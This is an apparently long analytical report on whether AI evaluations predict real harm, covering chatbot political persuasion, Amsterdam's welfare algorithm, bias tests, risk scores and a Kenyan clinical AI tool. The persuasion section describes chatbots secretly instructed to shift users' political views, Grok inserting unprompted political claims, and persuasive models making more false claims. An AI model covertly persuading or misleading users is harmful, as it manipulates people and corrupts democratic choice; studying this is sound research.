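Many testers could object that forecasting isn't their job. A red team that gets the chatbot to tell someone to ignore an eviction notice has found a hazard, and the office can fix it without knowing how often it would have occurred. Judging the red team by its forecasts would be unfair, since the problems it finds are, at best, fixed before they cause harm. Kaur's analysis partly supports this view, because one reproduced failure proves that a model can misbehave, whatever its failure rate. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that evaluation results alone can't express risk.

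The objection is right about the red team, but it doesn't apply to the decision to launch. If the office launches the chatbot after the red team's fixes, it assumes that the remaining harm will be acceptable, and if it cancels the launch, it assumes that the chatbot would do more harm than the telephone line. Both assumptions are forecasts, and they are harder to check and correct if nobody writes them down. Testers who only list hazards can leave the forecast to someone else, but testers who conclude that the system is safe to release have made a forecast and should defend it.

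Kaur argues that a test can support such a forecast only if it has enough items, its inputs are realistic, and a pass reflects more than having learned to pass those particular items. Kaur compares this with medicine, where a substitute measure can support claims about patients' outcomes only if it predicts those outcomes in the patients concerned.

The office could score the red team's hazard-finding separately. After a year, it could list every kind of serious failure that occurred and count how many the red team had reported. If there were 12 kinds and the red team had reported 9, it missed a quarter of them. This score understates how well a good red team did because it leaves out the failures that the office fixed before launch, so the office should report those alongside it.

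### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

- What did the evaluators predict, in numbers, and did they write it down before release?
- Which outcome counts as harm, who measures it, and for how long?
- Would a different way of marking the answers have changed the result?
- Did the test predict better than a simple rival, such as the previous version's record or a score for general capability?
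- How many systems is the comparison based on, and how much do their scores differ?
- What happened to the systems that failed?
- What did the developer change because of the test, and does the forecast describe the system before or after those changes?
- Do the users, languages and software in the test match those in actual use?
- Which harms did the evaluators leave out?
- If they found no failures, how high could the failure rate still be?
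- What result would have stopped the release?

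## Political persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

In 2026, one team measured political persuasion in both a test and ordinary use, in the same group of people, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Before then, nearly all the evidence came from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Those experiments found large effects, but the 2026 field experiment found a small one.

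### Persuasion in paid conversations

In the largest set of survey experiments, the AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). People rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale, exchanged 2 to 10 messages with the model, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's ratings by 11.8 points compared with the control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1.

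These conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The team also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
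| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter, which many people worry AI will do, added the least to persuasion. Picking replies with a second model is more worrying because people with little computing power can use it. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

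The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. The team used a language model to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that makes many more claims also makes more mistakes.

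*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use facts on newer models. The instruction slightly raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4 but cut that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. An evaluator who tries only one instruction may therefore badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

The same paper compared chatbots with a real form of campaigning, a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents rose by 13.5 points with the video and by an average of 20.3 points with the four chatbots. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, which covered voters in three elections and used 12 models, also found that arguing with information made the models more persuasive. It compared the models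 with campaign advertising using figures from earlier experiments, which Chen, Kalla and Le consider a weak comparison because the participants and settings differed.

### Expert opponents and political action

A chatbot that is more persuasive than a short video might still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of these people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the debaters chose the issues.

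| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. All the contests were text exchanges between strangers, so they don't show whether AI would beat a canvasser on the doorstep.

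Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the week before an election would therefore matter much more than one months earlier.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations affected opinions and signing differently. Arguing with facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who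 already supported it.

The team found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and warns that studies of opinions may be of little use for predicting behaviour. The evidence for this is limited. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instruction, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. Still, an evaluator interested in behaviour would be wise to measure it directly.

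### The cost of reaching a voter

These researchers all paid their participants. The 2025 study of 77,000 people already questioned whether many would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot if they weren't paid.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading a voter with a chatbot. It draws on the idea from political science that a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure only the second step. To estimate the first, the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and counted how many did. Dividing the cost of each contact by the share of contacted people who are persuaded gives the cost per persuaded voter.

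| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper here, but the comparison depends heavily on how much of the advert's effect is assumed to survive outside the experiment. People watch an advert less attentively at home, so the team asked 12 experts to estimate how much would survive and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer, 14 per cent, would bring the cost of the advert down to about $7 per persuaded voter. The team did not discount the chatbot figures in this way, although it acknowledges that they may be too optimistic.

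Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The team concluded that chatbots weren't yet a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

That conclusion applies to a campaign that has to buy people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has their attention, and could change the chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed at once, but they might not notice a subtler change.

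### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well subtler persuasion works. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

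| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view when it had an opening | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against the user's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The team chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and AI. The hidden instruction was for the chatbot to add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only if an opening came up. Supporters of basic income got arguments against it, and opponents got arguments for it. The few participants who were neutral got one or the other at random. Every participant received $4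 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

After eight weeks, quiet persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with quiet persuasion and 21 with open persuasion. The smaller effect on attitudes is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations.

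The chatbot service could persuade people. In an earlier test, the team paid the same users to discuss social media and gave some of their chatbots a hidden instruction to defend it. The views of users with those chatbots moved by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the views of users whose chatbots presented both sides.

### Why the effect was so small

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Five weeks into the eight-week experiment, only a third of the quiet-persuasion group had seen any mention of basic income. The team then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

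Not every mention argued the intended side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the quiet-persuasion group raised the chance of at least one conversation that did so by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect on the whole group by this figure estimates the effect on those reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instruction changed views only through those conversations. If the message had moved the people it reached by 0.36, as much as an open conversation did, the whole group would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. Quiet persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion because its message reached only about half the people and moved them about a fifth as much.

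The effect may have been weaker partly because the chatbot said less about basic income and mentioned it only as an aside in a discussion of something else. A typical conversation that mentioned basic income had about 54 words on it, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. More asides didn't seem to strengthen the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

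Timing probably matters too. The team measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people in the quiet group had seen their last argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. This group wasn't random, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the UK experiments, it would also fall to about 0.14 after a month. The team could have checked this with a second survey planned for four weeks later, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

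The survey experiments left out exposure, a step between a test result and harm, because they paid everyone to have the conversation and so set exposure to 100 per cent. The field experiment also shows that accounting for exposure isn't enough for an accurate forecast. Multiplying the survey result by the measured exposure would have given a forecast of 0.18, five times too high, because the messages that reach people in ordinary use are weaker than those in the survey experiments.

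### What a determined company could do

Velez and colleagues point out that their result could be wrong in either direction. Several aspects of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Views on basic income should be easy to change, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive subject or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the chatbot and added features that steered users towards economics.

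Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the team didn't train the models to be more persuasive, although such training worked well in the UK experiments. The chatbot also didn't rely on biased sources, as a manipulative one might. Participants had used the service for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

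A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the quiet group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The team thinks this suggests that manipulation could drive customers away. However, the quiet group didn't use the chatbot measurably less during the study, perhaps because the payments kept them using it. Outsiders could also check for manipulation by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers become more political.

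A small effect could still matter in a close election. Suppose a third of voters use one company's chatbot, and quiet persuasion raises support for a ballot proposal by 1 percentage point among them. Support among all voters would rise by a third of a point, enough to change a very close result. The 1-point estimate is rough, though, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. It also comes from chatbots arguing against each person's own view. A company that wanted a proposal to pass would push everyone the same way, and it would gain no votes from people who already supported the proposal.

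### From the 2024 warnings to the 2026 midterms

The available evidence suggests that warnings about chatbots' influence on elections were premature for 2024. One such warning was a May 2023 Business Insider article headlined "The next election can't handle a world powered by ChatGPT", which Velez and colleagues cite for the fear that a chatbot could shift people's views without their noticing. The first survey experiments by Chen and colleagues, which began the month after the 2024 US election, found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a person making the same case, and much harder to reach voters with. In a study of its own product, Anthropic used its Clio tool to examine how people used Claude around the election. It described the potential for abuse as low, partly because Claude produced only text and so couldn't make fake videos. Neither source measured votes, so they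 can't show that chatbots had no effect.

By the 2026 midterm elections, chatbots could influence many more people. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes a mid-October Pew Research Center survey in which 40 per cent of those users wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That is about 3 per cent of all adults, or roughly 8 million people. Estimates of use depend heavily on the wording of the question. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports an April poll of 1,000 adults in which 56 per cent said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44 per cent who did so at least occasionally. But 63 per cent weren't comfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

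Political use looks much rarer in records of conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. On the team's own service, 0.74 per cent of conversations were about the midterms. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that users get information rather than recommendations and seek more of it near elections.

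The surveys and the records are consistent, because the surveys count people and the records count conversations. Someone who asks about the ballot in one of their 200 conversations a month counts as an election user in Pew's survey, but only half a per cent of their conversations are about the election. The number of people is the better measure of exposure to persuasion, since one long conversation can be enough to change a vote.

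NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes such a conversation. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. The field experiment provides little evidence about voters like Johnson, who raise politics themselves and want a detailed answer. Such an answer would give a biased chatbot far more opportunity to influence them than a sentence or two about basic income. Velez and colleagues expect people who bring up politics to be especially hard to persuade, because they tend to be the most engaged. That may not be true of someone who asks about an obscure local race because they have no view on it.

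None of these surveys or records shows whether a chatbot changed anyone's vote in the midterms. Researchers could find out by offering a chatbot for looking up candidates to a random half of a panel of voters, then asking everyone how they voted. To detect a shift of 1 percentage point in an evenly split race, by the usual standards, they would need about 39,000 people in each half, even if everyone who received the offer used the chatbot and nobody else did. If the offer raised use by only 25 percentage points, they would need about 630,000 in each half. Adjusting for how each person voted last time would reduce these numbers, but a shift large enough to decide a close election could still be too small for most studies to detect.

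## Fairness tests and live results in public services

Amsterdam measured how often a welfare algorithm wrongly flagged people for investigation, both in a test and in live use. In the test, the city found a bias against migrants and corrected it. In live use, the algorithm wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than migrants, and women more often than men.

The algorithm, Smart Check, was a statistical model that the city wanted to use in place of caseworkers to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, staff checked every flag and a person made the final decision. A wrong flag could still do harm, because investigators can demand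 bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

### Four ways to measure a wrong flag

Amsterdam judged fairness by the "false positive share", the proportion of a group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. It wanted this share to be equal across groups, so that applicants in every group would be equally likely to face a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model on this measure and three others.

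| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who didn't warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. No correction could have removed all of these gaps, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applicants who didn't warrant investigation. That last share works out at 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for the others. If the city had equalised the false positive shares in these data, a non-Dutch applicant who didn't warrant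 investigation would still have been about 30 per cent more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. The two measures are closer in ordinary use, where far fewer applications warrant investigation.

All four measures depend on city staff's judgement of which applications warranted investigation, which the city admitted was subjective. If staff were harsher on one group, the measures would count some of the wrong flags in that group as correct.

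### The test and the correction

Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, adds that men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

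The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before launching an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant's application had warranted investigation, and more weight to cases where it had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Nationality wasn't among the model's 15 inputs, so the new weights worked indirectly, by weakening the link between a high score and traits common among non-Western applicants.

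After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap. The city hadn't checked whether the model treated parents differently.

In the Algorithm Register, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, selected applications better than staff did, and would lead to fewer needless investigations. The city gave no numbers with these public predictions.

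### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications between April and August 2023. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had meant to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that warranted investigation.

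The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts draw on the same records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' code themselves and sent back totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

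Neither account has a good comparison with caseworkers, because the model replaced them during the pilot. The city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) warn that such before-and-after comparisons mislead if the applicants have changed or if results were already rising or falling. Sending a randomly chosen half of the applications to caseworkers would have avoided this problem.

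The pilot was also small for measuring bias. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. On these assumptions, the city would need about 3,200 people of each sex to detect such a difference reliably. Bias is even harder to measure in smaller groups. If 200 of the applicants were non-Dutch women and the model's true rate of wrong flags for them was 10 per cent, the pilot could easily have found a rate anywhere from 6 to 14 per cent.

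### Whether the city could have known

The city could probably have foreseen that the model would flag too many people. More than half of the cases in the model's training data had warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on data like this will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would easily have fixed this.

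Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those who applied during the pandemic. The correction may have fit the older data too closely. Staff may also have judged flagged applications differently once their decisions had consequences, or the flag itself may have swayed them, although the city trained them not to trust it too much.

A second test with no consequences for applicants could have separated some of these explanations. By the time the pilot began, the city had about a year of applications newer than those in its first test. It could have run the corrected model on them and had investigators check the results. The new bias would probably have shown up if the cause was a change in applicants or a correction that worked only on old data, but it wouldn't have if the cause was staff behaving differently in live use.

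The researcher Hilde Weerts is more pessimistic. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. That goes too far for wrong flags, since Amsterdam found its first bias without actually investigating anyone. But she is right about any bias that arises only when staff and applicants respond to a live system.

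### Builders and opponents

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. At the pilot's pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications. This might have been barely enough to settle the comparison between men and women, but not comparisons between smaller groups.

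Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It argued that checking everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs in response, including age, but went ahead. The city had also completed data protection and human rights assessments, which didn't stop the project.

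Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He thought it wrong to judge people by data on past behaviour, an objection that no bias test can resolve. He also warned that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants overall while it still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Tests could check this prediction, but the pilot was far too small to do so. The wider gap for parents was, however, the kind of side effect he had in mind.

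Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. This is a good argument against stopping it because of bias alone. But there is little reason to use a model that increases investigations and is hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, even if it is no more biased than they are.

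### Bias tests for language models

Amsterdam tested its model on real applications, but developers of language models often test for bias with short, artificial prompts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests predict bias in more realistic tasks.

Researchers adapted a standard test that gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. They then asked the same models to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do each job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. For both kinds of test, they calculated how evenly the model treated the sexes, how far it leaned towards one sex overall, and how closely it followed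 stereotypes about jobs.

Across nine models, the standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Using the standard test to pick the model least biased in the realistic tasks would have worked no better than picking at random. Scores on one realistic task mostly didn't predict scores on another either. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still produce biased English exercises, so a teacher would have to test the exercises directly.

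With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The study also covers only one kind of bias. Lum and colleagues say that nobody has validated their realistic tasks for practical decisions, and these tasks, like the standard test, measure only a model's output.

Later work is mixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that a model's associations between groups and social status do not reliably predict bias in its decisions. It also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no correlation that held across settings. But *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites two studies that found stronger links, in models used through prompts and in models that summarise text.

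Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes earlier conflicting findings to inconsistent measures, and uses the same measure before and after prompting. It examines whether a model is still biased on the same occupations when prompted. Lum and colleagues asked whether a test can identify the less biased model, which is what a buyer choosing between models needs to know. A test could correctly predict the occupations on which each model stays biased and still fail to identify the less biased model, for example if every model associates nurses with women but prompting reduces the bias far more in some models than in others.

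*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers one reason artificial tests transfer poorly to realistic text. The word that marks someone's group stands out in an artificial sentence but is a small part of a long passage in ordinary text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the paper's bias detection scored 1.0 on artificial pairs of texts but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

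### Judges who depart from the score

An accurate prediction may not improve a public service if officials don't act on it. American courts had this problem with pretrial risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or commit a crime.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on records of defendants arrested in New York City. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the team started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In their simulation, following the model could cut failures to appear and similar offences by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing these offences.

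A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when making bail decisions. It made release without a cash payment the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky cases. Bail decisions changed markedly after the law, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for regional trends, she found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

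Kentucky used a simpler score in a different population, so its results don't refute the New York simulation. But the simulation assumed that judges would follow the model's recommendations. Suppose a score recommends releasing 1,000 people whom judges would otherwise detain, and judges overrule it in 700 cases. Only 300 more people go free, and they may not be the ones for whom the score is most accurate. A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score, such as a threat the defendant made in court, so following the score more often wouldn't always improve the outcome.

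An evaluator can include the officials in the test by randomly assigning whole courts or welfare offices to use a score or not. Wilder and Zhou recommend assigning groups when a system allocates resources across a population, though they acknowledge that this is hard with a single partner organisation. The trial would have to run for years. In Kentucky, a trial of a few months would have measured the judges' first response and missed their return to old habits.

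## Health advice and emotional support

Clinicians can ignore an AI system's advice, just as judges can ignore a risk score. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had this problem with AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. GPT-4o had outscored clinicians on written questions, and Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult. But two studies found no clear effect on patient outcomes.

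### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning but can keep the original decision.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians. They found that all five models significantly outperformed the clinicians, with GPT-4o averaging 4.48 out of 5. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* reports a similar result for Kenya, though GPT-4o wasn't among the models tested.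 Both benchmarks compare models with clinicians, but neither measures how well clinicians do with a model's help, which is what a clinic needs to know.

Penda's own early check was too favourable. Its quality team reviewed 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from later the same year and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent, even though 99 per cent of the guidance matched local guidelines. If the true rate had been 7.8 per cent all along, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently, or the tool changed in between. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. In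 another 118 visits, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied an improved version of the tool over 39,849 visits. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reported a separate, later trial that ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients.

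| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors (first study) | 35% | 29% | Yes |
| Treatment errors (first study) | 57% | 49% | Yes |
| Not feeling better after 8 days (first study) | 4.3% | 3.8% | No |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% | No |

The error rates in the table are derived from the reductions that Korom and colleagues published. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

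### Why patients' results changed so little

The fall in errors may partly reflect better note-taking. The doctors who checked for errors saw only the notes, so a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement would hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

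Language models' ratings of the same kind of notes showed a larger benefit. Treatment errors fell by 21.5 per cent in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7 per cent in the doctors'. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because another language model was checking the clinicians' notes as they wrote them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

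The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis, though two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The trial also found more improvement in clinicians' notes than in how patients fared. A panel of Kenyan doctors was more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had AI Consult, but patients were equally satisfied with or without it, and treatment failed about as often.

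After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult lowered the odds of treatment failure in the trial by 23 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so AI Consult may have had no effect or even raised the odds. The raw failure rate was higher in the AI group, probably because the two groups' patients came from different clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group but only 9 per cent of the control group.

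The team planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall to 1.5 per cent would take about 16,000 patients per group, allowing for similar results among patients of the same clinician. The trial had about 4,700. Its result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

Most patients recover whatever the clinician does, so avoiding an error would often make no difference after two weeks. In other cases, the benefit might appear only much later. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who says AI Consult helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A child with an undetected defect might well seem fine after 14 days, so the trial could miss the benefit of catching it.

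Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure too. In the first study, 12.3 per cent of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who received inappropriate ones. A clinic that judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere would reward inappropriate prescribing.

How Penda introduced the tool also seems to have mattered. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda's staff watched them at work and found that the tool responded too slowly when many people used it at once, which testing before launch hadn't revealed. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20 per cent but stayed at 40 per cent in the other group, where the tool ran without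 showing its warnings.

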